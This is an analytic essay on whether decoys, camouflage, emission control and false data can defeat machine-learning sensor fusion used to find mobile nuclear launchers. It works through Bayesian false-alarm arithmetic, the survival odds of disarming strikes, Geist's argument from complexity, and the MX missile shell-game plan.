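# Can Decoys, Concealment and False Data Defeat Military AI Sensor Fusion?

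## Hidden forces and the systems that search for them

Most nuclear-armed states keep some of their weapons on the move or under the sea so that an enemy does not know where to aim. A second-strike force consists of weapons that should survive an attack and can then retaliate. A counterforce strike aims to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. As long as nobody can count on such a strike working, nuclear states have little reason to strike first or race for more arms, which strategists call strategic stability.

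Sensor fusion may change this by combining data from several kinds of sensor, such as cameras, radar, radio receivers and underwater microphones, into one estimate of what is where. Machine learning can now do much of this work, on far more data than human analysts could review. The side protecting an asset (the hider) can respond with decoys, camouflage, radio silence and false data. If these still work against the side trying to find the asset (the seeker), forecasts that AI will undo nuclear deterrence are probably wrong, or at least premature. If they fail, states that rely on hidden forces have a serious problem.

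A second-strike force can deter an attack even if only a small fraction of it stays hidden, so the seeker may have to find almost all of it. Suppose a state has 100 mobile missiles with one warhead each, and the seeker finds and destroys 95 of them. That would be a triumph in an ordinary war, but the five remaining warheads could hit five cities, and few leaders would accept that. The seeker also has to be confident of success before it attacks, because it gets no second try.

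### How the forces hide

A road-mobile launcher is a heavy truck that carries a missile, raises it upright and fires it. Bracken (2020) writes in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* that since the 1990s mobile missiles have become the preferred nuclear weapon of nearly every nuclear state except the United States, because precision weapons can hit anything at a fixed location. Britain and France are also exceptions, since they rely mainly on submarines. In peacetime, many launchers sit in garrisons already known to the side searching for them. In a crisis, they leave and hide by moving, parking under trees or in sheds and tunnels, and mixing with other traffic.

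Their safety therefore depends on somebody ordering them out in time. According to Bracken, no country has ever dispersed its whole mobile force, and doing so could provoke an attack. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) warn in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that even a seeker that cannot follow launchers on the road might detect preparations for leaving base and conclude that it must attack immediately or lose the chance.

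A ballistic missile submarine hides in seawater, which stops light and radar waves within a short distance, so searchers rely mostly on sound. In port it is as exposed as any ship. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a slow, deep submarine raises no surface waves that radar could detect, although some writers expect radar satellites to find submerged submarines this way.

Mobile command posts are trucks, trains or aircraft from which leaders and officers can still give orders after an attack. They can look much like other vehicles, but they have to communicate, and a distinctive radio transmission gives away their position even when they are well camouflaged. There are also fewer of them than launchers, so finding each one matters more.

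### A fused search, step by step

The search begins with the collection of images and radar data. Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight and produce the most readable pictures. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) illuminates the ground with its own radio waves, so it works at night and through cloud. The satellite records a long series of echoes as it moves along its orbit. The delay of each echo gives the distance to a patch of ground, and the shift in its frequency gives the direction. A computer combines thousands of echoes into an image as sharp as one from a far longer antenna. Ground moving-target indication (GMTI) radar uses the same frequency shift to distinguish moving vehicles from the stationary ground. It plots them as dots on a map and does not show what they look like. The two kinds of radar complement each other because a parked launcher disappears from the GMTI display,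 while a moving one appears smeared or displaced in a SAR image.

Signals intelligence (SIGINT) intercepts radio, radar and other emissions. Several satellites that receive the same transmission can locate its source by triangulation. Acoustic sensors, mainly underwater microphones on the seabed or towed behind ships, help find submarines. Bracken adds drone video, phone tracking, hacked computers and human informants, and argues that the breakthrough will come from combining many such "touchpoints", since no single sensor can deliver it. Bracken compares this to Uber, which combines a phone network, a map service and a payment system into one product. The comparison shows how ordinary technologies can combine into something new, but it is limited because Uber's drivers share their locations willingly, while military forces try to hide theirs.

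The next step is detection, which means judging that something is there, for instance because a bright radar echo appears in a clearing that was empty last week. Classification means judging what it is. Both rely on the object's signature, which is everything about it that a sensor can pick up: shape, heat, radar echo, radio emissions, sound and behavior. A neural network learns to classify from large numbers of labeled examples. These exist for most military vehicles, but there are few or none for an enemy's nuclear launchers under wartime camouflage. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) lists poor training data and enemy interference among the technical weaknesses that could raise nuclear risks.

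Fusion can happen at several points in this process, and the choice matters to the side that is hiding. The earliest is fusion of raw data, in which software aligns an optical and a radar image of the same ground, pixel by pixel, and feeds both into one model. This preserves faint clues, such as a weak shadow that coincides with a weak echo. But the images have to match closely in place and time, and a radio intercept can't sensibly be aligned with pixels.

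In feature fusion, each sensor's software first reduces its data to measurements, such as the length of a vehicle, the strength of its echo and the frequency of its radio. One model then weighs the measurements together. Decision fusion combines only the conclusion drawn from each sensor's data, such as "probably a launcher". It is the easiest method to build, because agencies can share conclusions without sharing raw data, but it discards the most information. A model that has both facts might flag an object with the outline of a launcher and a cold engine. The mismatch may go unnoticed if the camera's software reports only "launcher". Real systems often mix the methods.

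The usual rule for combining sensor reports is to multiply their likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a report is if the object is a real target than if it is not. If the camera's report has a ratio of ten and the radar's has a ratio of five, the combined ratio is fifty, provided the sensors' errors are independent. A decoy with the right shape and radar echo breaks that condition because it misleads both sensors at once, so multiplying the ratios makes the seeker overestimate the probability that the object is a real target.

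Association means deciding which reports belong to the same object. Suppose a SAR image at 10:00 shows a probable launcher at a crossroads, an intercept at 10:12 places a military radio four kilometers away, and moving-target radar at 10:20 shows six vehicles on the road between them. The seeker may have found one launcher, or a launcher, a radio truck and some farm traffic. Tracking then follows the object over time by predicting where it will be at the next look and matching whatever appears there to the same object.

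Radar satellites can lose track of a moving vehicle within minutes. The Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007) simulated a single vehicle moving at random at 10 meters per second among similar vehicles in North Korea. The average track lasted under four minutes for most of the constellations examined, and five to six minutes for the one with the largest antennas, which was too short for an aircraft to arrive and find the target. The Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example*, a research proposal by an applicant with a physics background, argues that earlier writers played down repeated gaps of tens of minutes in which a launcher could move tens of kilometers unobserved. At 10 meters per second, a launcher covers 18 kilometers in half an hour, and if the roads allow every direction, it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,000 square kilometers.

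Before any attack, analysts compare the machine's candidate with the original images and older pictures of the same place, and a commander decides whether to strike. The best-known system of this kind is the US military's Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to identify objects in drone video with machine learning. It is now a software platform, supplied mainly by Palantir, that combines many data feeds on one map, marks possible targets and lets staff pass them to units that can strike. Public information about Maven concerns conventional war, and how the United States tracks nuclear launchers is secret. Human review takes time and can become a formality under pressure. McDonnell and colleagues list misplaced trust in AI and shorter decision times among the human dangers.

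Long-range ballistic missiles fly for 20 to 40 minutes, and cruise missiles would need hours to reach nuclear targets deep inside Russia or China, so a mobile launcher can move before the strike arrives. Fetter and Sankaran add that the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive new target data in flight, for fear that an enemy could interfere with the updates, and that ballistic missile warheads cannot maneuver once released, about ten minutes after launch. The alternative is to barrage everywhere the launcher could have gone. They estimate that this would take several to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen for one that can choose among roads or leave them. Against 100 launchers, a dozen warheads each would total 1,200, and three dozen each would total 3,600, more than twice the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START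 treaty allowed the United States.

### How much the satellites cover

Optical satellites have become small, cheap and numerous. The company Planet's SkySats weigh 110 kilograms, cost under $5 million each and show details half a meter across, and 21 of them can photograph a given place about six times a day. But they can't see the ground at night or through cloud. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that, on average, optical satellites can usefully observe land for about 30% of all hours. They also found that two American submarine bases and two bomber bases all had daylight and clear enough skies at the same time in only 64 of the 8,760 hours in 2021. That figure matters for a surprise attack, which needs every target at once, but a seeker mapping garrisons over several months can wait for clear weather.

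Persistent search depends on radar, but for years radar satellites were too expensive. The Congressional Budget Office compared four possible constellations, using North Korea as its example.

| Constellation (2007 designs) | Area per day at 1-meter resolution | Area per day at 0.1-meter resolution | Cost over 20 years of operation (2007 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 satellites, 40 m² antennas | 340,000 km² | 3,160 km² | $26–40 billion |
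| 9 satellites, 40 m² antennas | 606,000 km² | 5,510 km² | $35–52 billion |
| 9 satellites, 100 m² antennas | 413,000 km² | 22,500 km² | $53–77 billion |
| 21 satellites, 40 m² antennas | 1,270,000 km² | 12,740 km² | $66–94 billion |

The middle columns show that any seeker must trade area for detail. A resolution of one meter is enough to notice a large truck, but a tenth of a meter is far better for telling which kind of truck it is. For the constellations with 40-square-meter antennas, the finer setting cuts the area covered each day about a hundredfold. A hider can therefore use up the seeker's scarcer high-resolution capacity by filling the wide-area images with objects that deserve a close look.

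Moving-target radar did worse in the same study. Seen from orbit, the ground moves at about 15,000 miles per hour, and the software has to find a vehicle whose speed differs from that by a few miles per hour. Under cautious assumptions about signal processing, the satellites with 40-square-meter antennas could detect a vehicle moving at 11 miles per hour only 1% to 7% of the time. The largest constellation could detect a vehicle going twice as fast 43% of the time. Under the most favorable assumptions, the highest detection rate was 64%. The Congressional Budget Office also calculated that if a launcher had just revealed its position by firing a missile, 35 to 45 satellites would give a 95% chance of locating it in the few minutes before it drove off, but a counterforce strike has to find launchers that have not fired.

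Small SAR satellites now cost perhaps $5–10 million each, compared with roughly $1 billion for one of the 2007 designs. The Finnish company ICEYE (2026) reported 76 satellites launched by July 2026, resolution as fine as 16 centimeters and production of 50 satellites a year. The European Space Agency (ESA) puts the number launched at 82. Some belong to governments, and not all are still working.

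They are also much weaker. How fast a radar can sweep a wide area for moving targets depends on its transmitting power multiplied by its antenna area. Fetter and Sankaran put that product at 4.1 for an ICEYE satellite in 2024 and 400 for the 2007 design, so all 82 satellites together come to about 336, less than one satellite of the 2007 design. The newest ICEYE models probably do better. Still, on these numbers a dollar buys at most about twice as much searching as it would have in 2007. The larger gain is in the frequency of coverage, because 82 satellites pass over a given place far more often than 21 do. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

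The National Reconnaissance Office, the US agency for spy satellites, is building a constellation of hundreds of satellites, including optical, radar and relay types, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX launches intelligence-gathering satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office* (2026). The agency does not publish their capabilities. In August 2026, its *News & Media* page also announced contracts for commercial radar and radio-frequency data, so the agency will have more data to fuse from both its own satellites and commercial sources.

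Moving-target radar in orbit is at an earlier stage. Canada's RADARSAT-2 detected cars driving at 8 kilometers per hour in a demonstration, but that is far from watching a country continuously. On July 31, 2026, the US Space Force activated its 77th Surveillance Squadron to track moving targets. Ayre (2026) writes in *Space Delta 7 Activates 77th Surveillance Squadron*, a Space Force press release, that the squadron already tracks targets continuously, but describes the constellation of "hundreds" of satellites as a future system. Breaking Defense (2025), citing a service spokesperson, had reported that the first satellites dedicated to tracking ground targets would not launch until 2028, and that earlier satellites could support the mission but had other main purposes. Most likely, the squadron now receives some moving-target data from those other satellites and the dedicated system does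 not yet exist. The $4.16 billion award to SpaceX described in Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program* pays for a separate system that tracks aircraft.

### Countermeasures, and what counts as defeat

The hider has four broad kinds of countermeasure. A decoy is a false object or emitter that the seeker is meant to mistake for a real target. Signature management reduces or changes a real target's signature so that the seeker misses it or takes it for something else. It includes nets, radar-absorbing materials and anti-simulation, which disguises a real target as an ordinary object, for example a missile launcher as a freight truck. Emission control limits radio, radar and other emissions that could reveal a position. Crews can send very short bursts, or use buried cables instead of radio. Spoofing feeds false signals into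 a sensor or data system that treats them as true. Jamming, by contrast, overwhelms a receiver with noise, and the seeker usually notices it.

Any of these can defeat a search by causing a miss, or false negative, in which the launcher is in the image but the system fails to detect it. They can also cause false alarms, or false positives. An attacker that cannot tell 100 launchers from 400 decoys has to fire a barrage at each of the 500 or guess which to leave out. Because real targets are rare among lookalikes, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Finally, they can cause delay. A decoy that an analyst exposes after an hour has still worked if the real launcher left during that hour. When missiles need 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, even a correctly located launcher may be gone before they hit.

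Defeat here means that the seeker cannot be confident of destroying nearly the whole force in one attack. By that standard, a hider can lose many launchers and still win, and one truck escaping one satellite proves almost nothing. The seeker also has difficulty gaining that confidence in peacetime. Fetter and Sankaran observe that a hider may never exercise with its full set of countermeasures before a war, so the seeker cannot test its algorithms against them. The seeker could learn from its mistakes during a long conventional war, but it would probably have no such chance before a nuclear first strike.

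## The arithmetic of finding a few targets among many lookalikes

A sensor that rarely makes mistakes can still produce a list that is mostly mistakes if real targets are rare enough. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the problem. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the number of real targets for every object that is something else:

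*odds after a report = odds before it × likelihood ratio of the report*

If there is one launcher for every 10,000 trucks, the odds that a vehicle picked at random is a launcher are 1 to 10,000. A report with a likelihood ratio of 9,000 is very strong evidence, but it only raises the odds to 9,000 to 10,000, so the vehicle is still slightly more likely to be a truck.

When a second sensor reports on the same vehicle, the seeker multiplies again:

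*odds after both reports = odds before × ratio of the first report × ratio of the second report, given the first*

When the sensors' errors are correlated, the second sensor's likelihood ratio has to be calculated from objects the first sensor has already flagged. The more often the same objects fool both sensors, the closer that ratio falls to one, where the second sensor provides no additional evidence.

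### One hundred launchers and a million trucks

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 launchers are on the roads among 1,000,000 ordinary trucks. That many trucks is plausible for a large country, since Fetter and Sankaran mention hundreds of thousands of semi-trucks on Soviet highways in the 1980s. Suppose also that the seeker's first sensor, together with its software, detects 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.01% of the trucks. It then reports 90 launchers and 100 trucks, so each reported object has a 47% chance of being a launcher.

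Fetter and Sankaran's estimate for the same error rate is much higher, at about 100 false targets for every true one. That implies roughly a million chances for error per launcher, a hundred times as many as in this example. The difference could come from a smaller missile force, from counting buses and other vehicles as well as trucks, or from repeated searching. If the software checks the same million trucks 100 times and its errors are independent each time, it raises about 10,000 false alarms for 100 launchers. In practice, the same odd-looking trucks would probably trigger many of these alarms, so there would be fewer separate false targets. Estimating the number of false alarms therefore requires knowing how many objects the software checks and how often, as well as its false-positive rate.

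The seeker can also improve its odds before any sensor data arrives. Heavy launchers can't use every road or bridge, and they start from known garrisons. If this rules out 99% of the trucks without ruling out any launchers, the first sensor leaves about one false target instead of 100. That helps as much as adding a second sensor, and it is probably the best reason to doubt estimates based on a whole country's traffic. The hider can respond by moving into busy traffic. Vick, Moore and colleagues (2002), in *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets*, a summary of RAND research for the US Air Force, describe forces hiding in civilian traffic, built-up areas and woods. They judge from experience in the Persian Gulf and Kosovo that this works particularly well for long-range mobile missiles and small units.

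Now the hider adds 500 decoys, and the first sensor accepts half of them. The list grows by 250 false targets, and the share of real launchers on it falls from 47% to 20%.

The seeker responds by requiring confirmation from a second sensor, which passes 90% of the launchers and only 1% of the trucks. The number of decoys that remain depends on how well the hider has made them resemble launchers to that sensor. The table shows two cases and, for comparison, a looser rule that accepts a report from either sensor.

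| Rule for accepting a target | Launchers kept (of 100) | Trucks kept (of 1,000,000) | Decoys kept (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor alone | 90 | 100 | 250 |
| Both sensors, second passes half the decoys | 81 | 1 | 125 |
| Both sensors, second passes 5% of the decoys | 81 | 1 | about 12 |
| Either sensor, second passes half the decoys | 99 | about 10,100 | 375 |

Fusion removes almost all the false alarms caused by ordinary trucks, but it helps much less against decoys. The two sensors' likelihood ratios for a target versus a truck are 9,000 and 90, so when both report a target, the odds that the object is a target rather than a truck are multiplied by 810,000. If decoys fool each sensor half the time, both ratios are only 1.8, and the same two reports multiply the odds of a target versus a decoy by only 3.24.

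These decoys also cause correlated errors. Across all the trucks and decoys, the second sensor is wrong only about 1% of the time. But among the 350 that the first sensor has already flagged, it is wrong about 36% of the time, because most of them are decoys, so its likelihood ratio drops from nearly 90 to 2.5. Ordinary traffic can produce a milder version of this, for instance if trucks carrying large pipes look like launchers to both camera and radar.

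A seeker that did not account for the decoys would estimate that its final list held 81 launchers and one truck, giving each object a 99% chance of being a real launcher. The true chance is 39% if the second sensor passes half the decoys, and 86% if it passes only 5%. A sensor that measures something the decoys lack is therefore far more useful than one that confirms what the seeker has already measured.

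Requiring sensors to agree also makes the seeker miss more launchers. The second sensor misses nine of the 90 that the first one found, and adding a third with the same detection rate would leave only 73. Accepting a report from either of the first two sensors keeps 99 launchers but also about 10,100 trucks, assuming that the second sensor has the same 1% error rate on all traffic. Better fusion software should outperform both simple rules by weighing a strong report from one sensor against a weak one from the other. But it would still have to trade missed launchers against false alarms, and it couldn't find a launcher that left no trace in any sensor's data.

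These calculations assume that the seeker knows its error rates. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force experiment with target-recognition software trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the data came instead from a sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles, the program was right 25% of the time while reporting a 90% success rate. The odds that it was right were 1 to 3, not 9 to 1, so anyone who trusted the program's figure would have overstated them 27-fold. The change of angle was enough to cause this error, without anyone trying to deceive the program.

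### What a disarming attack demands

Finding 81 of 100 launchers falls far short of what a disarming attack needs, and the chance of destroying them all falls with each additional launcher. If the seeker has a 97% chance of finding and destroying each launcher, and the chances are independent, it has about a 5% chance of destroying all 100 (0.97 to the 100th power). At 99% per launcher, that chance is about 37%. A 90% chance of destroying all 100 would require about 99.9% per launcher.

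The attacker's odds depend heavily on how many launchers it faces. A 97% chance of success against each of ten launchers gives a 74% chance of success against all ten. A nuclear state with few launchers therefore gets much less protection from this arithmetic than Russia or China does.

It also matters how many surviving launchers the attacker would accept. If the attacker has a 97% chance of destroying each launcher, an average of three survive, and there is a 92% chance that no more than five do. Strategists have never agreed on how many survivors are enough to deter an attack. Clary (2022), in *Survivability in the New Era of Counterforce*, recalls that US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted American forces to be able to destroy 30% of the Soviet population, half its industry and 150 cities after a Soviet surprise attack. The journalist Richard Rovere argued that even ten hydrogen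 bombs and ten obsolete bombers would make it folly to attack their owner. By McNamara's measure, five surviving missiles would be far too few to deter anyone. Rovere's view seems closer to how leaders would think about losing five cities, but nobody can prove it.

The calculations so far assume that each launcher's fate is independent of the others', which is unrealistic. An early warning would let every launcher move, and a new kind of camouflage might hide every launcher that carried it. Suppose the seeker's system works as designed 95% of the time and then destroys each launcher with a probability of 99.9%, while in the other 5% of cases a shared failure lowers that probability to 42%. The average is still 97%, but the attack now destroys all 100 launchers about 86% of the time, instead of 5%. When the shared failure occurs, about 58 launchers survive.

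Shared causes of failure can therefore make a perfect attack far more likely than multiplying 97% by itself 100 times suggests, so that calculation doesn't show that a disarming strike is hopeless. But the attacker's odds then depend heavily on whether the chance of a general failure is 5%, 1% or 30%. The attacker has little basis for estimating that chance, because it depends partly on countermeasures that the hider has never used in peacetime.

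Extra warheads can make up for warheads that fail, but not for errors in a launcher's location. Suppose the seeker has the right location for 99% of launchers and each warhead works 90% of the time. One warhead per launcher gives an 89% chance of destroying it, two give 98%, and three give just under 99%. Further warheads aimed at the same spot can't raise the chance above 99%, because the other 1% of launchers are somewhere else.

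A barrage needs only a rough location for each launcher, but it uses many warheads on every false target. At a dozen warheads per object, the upper end of Fetter and Sankaran's range for a launcher confined to a single road, attacking the 207 objects that passed both sensors would take 2,484 warheads. If the second sensor had rejected 95% of the decoys, the list would have 94 objects and take 1,128 warheads. The first total is well above New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, and the second is below it. The quality of the decoys could therefore determine whether the attacker has enough warheads for a barrage. In both cases, the 19 launchers missing from the list would survive.

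Missile defense could relax the standard further by stopping whatever the first strike misses. In the blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale puts the current US defense at 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. Firing four at each warhead would stop it about 96% of the time, if the interceptors fail independently. Against three surviving missiles with one warhead each, the defense would stop all of them about 88% of the time. If each missile carried four warheads, the defense would face twelve but have enough interceptors to fire four at only eleven of them. The post calls existing defenses grossly inadequate, and its case for a successful strike depends on AI making thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 space-based ones affordable by the mid-2030s.

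The same post's stronger point is that an attack without warning would catch most mobile launchers in their garrisons. Lookalikes therefore protect a force only after it has dispersed.

Clary doubts that leaders in a crisis would ever be assured of a successful first strike, and concludes that they would be unlikely to attempt one. This is partly because, at the margin, the means of carrying out a successful first strike still cost more than the means of surviving one. That fits the worked example, in which another 500 decoys of the better kind add 125 false targets that pass both sensors. Covering each of those with a dozen warheads takes 1,500 more warheads, and few hiders would have to spend as much on the decoys as the attacker would on the warheads.

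Clary also looks at how long nuclear states took, after their first nuclear device, to field forces that could survive an attack, counting missiles in silos, on mobile launchers or at sea as survivable. The wait ranged from six years for Israel to 21 for India, with a median of 16. Even then, China had so few of its first truly survivable missile, the mobile DF-31 of the late 2000s, that a tiny failure of concealment might have endangered the whole force. No nuclear state suffered a disarming nuclear attack during these periods, which is limited evidence that uncertainty deters even when concealment is poor. Potential attackers had other reasons for restraint, and for much of that time their sensors were far worse than today's. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, the political scientists whom Clary is answering, argue that better sensors and more accurate weapons have made arsenals much harder to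 protect.

### Would more data and computing power solve the problem?

Edward Geist, a policy researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that collecting more data and buying more computers will not give the seeker a complete picture of the battlefield. According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online, the book has three appendices, which cover the mathematics of tracking, a Bayesian view of camouflage, concealment and deception, and a model of "ontological confrontation". Geist's main argument has two parts, which Lin's admiring review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), sets out separately.

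The first part is about data that are unreliable because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. The seeker needs a theory of which reports to ignore or discount, and it can't get that theory from the reports themselves. It would also need to know whether to trust any other data about their reliability. In the worked example, the theory consists of how many decoys exist and how many of them each sensor accepts. The seeker can't learn either number by taking more photographs of the same roads.

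This shows that the seeker can't be certain, but it may still be confident, because some evidence is harder to fake. A vehicle that the seeker has followed from a known missile garrison is a real launcher, or at least an expensive fake, so the seeker can use the vehicle to check its sensors. A spy or a captured decoy would also help. But these checks only show how launchers and decoys look in peacetime, or how they looked when the spy last saw them.

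The hider is better placed to test than the seeker. Lin notes that it knows its own forces better and can try countermeasures against simulated attacks. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) make the same point in *Military Deception*, an article that anticipates parts of the book. They argue that hiders can model their forces from their own operations, while finders have to work from noisy, incomplete and possibly false data. But the hider doesn't know exactly what the seeker's sensors can measure, so a decoy that fools the hider's own radar may have a flaw that a better radar would reveal.

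Geist's second argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A set of sensor reports is compatible with many arrangements of objects on the ground. More data can rule some of these out, but it also gives the computer more to reconcile, and according to Geist the work can grow faster than anyone can add computing power. Attackers need the answer within minutes to strike mobile launchers, so a calculation that would eventually produce it may still be too slow to use.

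In tracking, a search with a modest number of possibilities can be harder than one with a huge number. If radar detects 20 similar vehicles at 10:00 and 20 at 10:05, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair the earlier detections with the later ones. A computer that tried a billion pairings a second would need about 77 years to try them all, but a standard method finds the best pairing in a fraction of a second without doing so. The problem becomes hard with three or more sets of detections, when the evidence for a track depends on all of them together. Computer scientists know of no method that quickly finds the best answer in every such case.

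Lin raises two objections of this kind. Complexity theory describes the worst case, and commanders may mostly face easier cases. Launchers hundreds of kilometers apart don't complicate one another's tracks, so a computer can break a national search into many small problems. Checking each of a million trucks for a launcher's shape is also easy to divide among machines, because the work grows only in proportion to the number of trucks. The calculations become hard where many similar vehicles mix, stop, disappear under cover and come out again.

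For Lin, the question is whether the system's designers can safely say that the worst case will never arise. In weather forecasting or parcel delivery, they might rely on experience, but here the hider can choose the case. The hider can send launchers and similar trucks through the same towns and tunnels, and needs to do so only where and when the seeker is looking. Any case that the seeker can't resolve in the time available is enough, even if it isn't the theoretical worst. But moving many vehicles together takes coordination and may produce radio traffic, and small forces may not have enough vehicles to do it.

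Lin's other objection is that the seeker may not need the best answer. Approximate methods often require far less computing, and some guarantee a result within, say, a factor of two of the best possible one. Lin adds that these guarantees fail if their assumptions about the structure of the problem are wrong. Geist and Blumenthal warn that a deceiver could exploit the errors of approximate methods. They also report that some analysts consider the usual methods for fusing many sensors and tracking many targets unsound, so that even a perfect implementation with good data might give the wrong answer. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of Geist's book, describes the shortcuts in fusion software as openings for decoys and synthetic signals.

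Lin's objections considerably weaken the complexity argument. Computers can already handle most of the search, and better algorithms will enlarge that share. The argument from unreliable data holds up better, since no amount of computing reveals how many decoys an enemy has built. Unreliable data also limits how much approximation can help, because an answer can be nearly optimal by the software's measure and still put the launcher in the wrong place. Suppose a launcher and a similar truck enter a tunnel together, one leaves to the north and the other to the south, and the sensors can't tell them apart. The launcher is almost equally likely to be in either direction. A faster computer can list both possibilities within a second, but the seeker still has to attack in both directions or accept an even chance of missing.

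## Decoys and disguise

A truck that enters a tunnel with a launcher protects the launcher only while no sensor can tell the two apart. A decoy or a disguised launcher also works only while no sensor can tell it from what it imitates, so the seeker will look for a feature the hider failed to copy.

### What a decoy has to match

A plywood launcher may fool a camera, but each additional sensor measures another property of the object that the decoy also has to match.

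| Feature | How the seeker observes it | What a convincing decoy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Optical satellites and drones | The right size, shape, color and shadow |
| Heat | Infrared sensors | Warmth in the right places that rises and falls as a real vehicle's would |
| Radar echo | SAR | A similar pattern of reflections from every angle |
| Emissions | SIGINT | Radio traffic that fits the vehicle's position and activity |
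| Weight and tracks | Detailed images and ground sensors | Similar ruts, and a route over roads and bridges that could carry a launcher |
| Movement | GMTI radar and repeated images | A launcher's speed, turns and stops |
| Support vehicles | Wide-area images | Guards, fuel trucks and command vehicles, real or false |
| Behavior over weeks | Stored data from all the sensors | Crews, maintenance and exercises on a believable schedule |

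Manufacturers can give a decoy the right appearance, heat and radar echo, and decoy transmitters can add radio traffic. In *Hedge with Non-Kinetic Defense* (2026), Keating, a US Navy officer, warns that an inflatable alone will not fool radar satellites and recommends adding radar reflectors and false signals. That advice concerns decoy aircraft, which can plausibly stand still on an airfield for days, whereas a launcher that never moves in a crisis looks suspicious. A decoy launcher that drives needs an engine, a driver and a chassis able to carry a heavy load, so making one means building most of a real launcher.

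Behavior is probably the most expensive feature to imitate, because the hider must pay for crews, fuel and guards every day. More people also know which vehicles are false, and any of them might tell a spy. A wartime decoy like those seen in Kosovo, Ukraine and Iran can succeed by attracting a single missile, but one that protects a nuclear force may have to withstand months of peacetime observation. The hider can avoid this by storing its decoys until a crisis. The seeker will then see far more launchers than it has ever counted, so it will know that most of them are false, though not which ones.

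A design flaw matters far more than chance defects in individual decoys. Suppose all 500 decoys in the previous section's example have engines that stay cold when a real launcher's would be warm. Until the seeker notices, 125 of them pass both sensors and the target list holds 207 objects. Once a spy, a captured decoy or a comparison with a launcher followed from its garrison reveals the difference, new software rejects every decoy at once. The list shrinks to 82 objects, 81 of them launchers. At a dozen warheads per object, a barrage takes 984 warheads instead of 2,484, and the hider may not know that anything has changed.

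To limit this danger, the hider can avoid any consistent difference between real and false targets. *Countermeasures* (2000), a study of missile defense by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, uses the term "signature diversity" for decoys that differ slightly from one another and from the real target. For example, some real launchers and some decoys could run warm while others stay cold, and some of each could travel with escorts. Reducing the real launcher's signature can also be cheaper than improving every decoy. If crews switch off the real engines when they park, parked decoys don't need engines.

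### Two hundred missiles in 4,600 shelters

In 1979, President Carter chose a plan to protect the new American MX missile by moving it among many identical shelters, because the United States feared that accurate Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy its fixed silos. *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability* (Medalia, 1981), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the plan as a giant shell game. Each of 200 missiles would have its own cluster of 23 shelters in Nevada and Utah, 4,600 in all. The Soviet Union would need at least 23 warheads to be sure of hitting one missile, which carried ten warheads. Attacking every shelter and the remaining silos would take 5,452 warheads, but the Soviet Union then had about 4,200 on its modern multiple-warhead missiles.

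The plan depended on what the Air Force called "preservation of location uncertainty". An enemy could locate a missile by its sound, communications, chemical traces, magnetism, nuclear radiation, ground vibration and heat. The Air Force had to hide all of these from satellites, spies and sensors that an agent might plant near the road, both when the missile was in its shelter and when it was moving.

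Its solution was to put a "mass simulator" wherever there was no missile, a 500,000-pound arch of steel and concrete that imitated the weight and other signatures of the missile and its launcher. About twice a year, a transporter would move the missile within its cluster, stopping at all 23 shelters. At each stop, the crew might leave the missile, collect it, or exchange one simulator for another, and all three were supposed to look the same to an observer. Maintenance crews would also have had to make visits to the shelters with simulators look as real as visits to the one with the missile.

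Because of arms-control limits, the Air Force also had to show the Soviet Union how many missiles there were without showing where they were. It planned removable doors in the shelters so that satellites could confirm that a cluster held no more than one missile. An earth mound across each cluster's entrance would take at least a day to move, making it hard to bring in extra missiles secretly.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, reviewed the plan in June 1981. The Christian Science Monitor's *More-secure MX systems studied* reported that the office counted multiple shelters among five feasible ways to give the missile a reasonable chance of surviving. But according to Medalia, it also called hiding the missiles' location "the equivalent of a new technology". In other words, it thought the scheme could work but that nobody yet knew how to make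 dummy and real missiles indistinguishable at this scale.

The office also had doubts about the number of shelters. It estimated that without treaty limits, the Soviet Union could have 7,000 warheads available for attacking them by 1990 and 12,000 by 1995. For 100 missiles to survive, the United States would then need 8,250 shelters and 360 missiles in 1990, and 12,500 shelters and 550 missiles in 1995. It would have to choose the size of the system years in advance. If it built 4,600 shelters and then discovered that it needed more, the missiles would not be safe until the mid-1990s.

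The number of shelters mattered so much because protection was far from proportional to it. In Medalia's example, the attacker has 2,700 warheads, 85% of them work, and each working warhead destroys a shelter. With 1,350 shelters and 59 missiles, the attacker can aim two warheads at every shelter, and about one missile survives. Doubling the shelters and missiles leaves about 18 survivors. With the full 4,600 shelters and 200 missiles, about 100 survive. False targets therefore use up warheads from the start but save few missiles until there are more targets than the attacker can cover.

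All of this would have been worthless if the simulators had differed from the missiles in even one feature that the Soviet Union could measure. Medalia points out that it could then have attacked 200 shelters instead of 4,600. Supporters replied that Soviet leaders could never be sure enough of such a discovery to risk their country on it. They also promised a permanent team of experts who would try to find the missiles, as the Navy already did with its submarines. Critics answered that the United States would never know whether it had kept the secret. Guy Barasch of Los Alamos National Laboratory thought the country could keep it in the 1980s but worried about "20 or 25 years from now".

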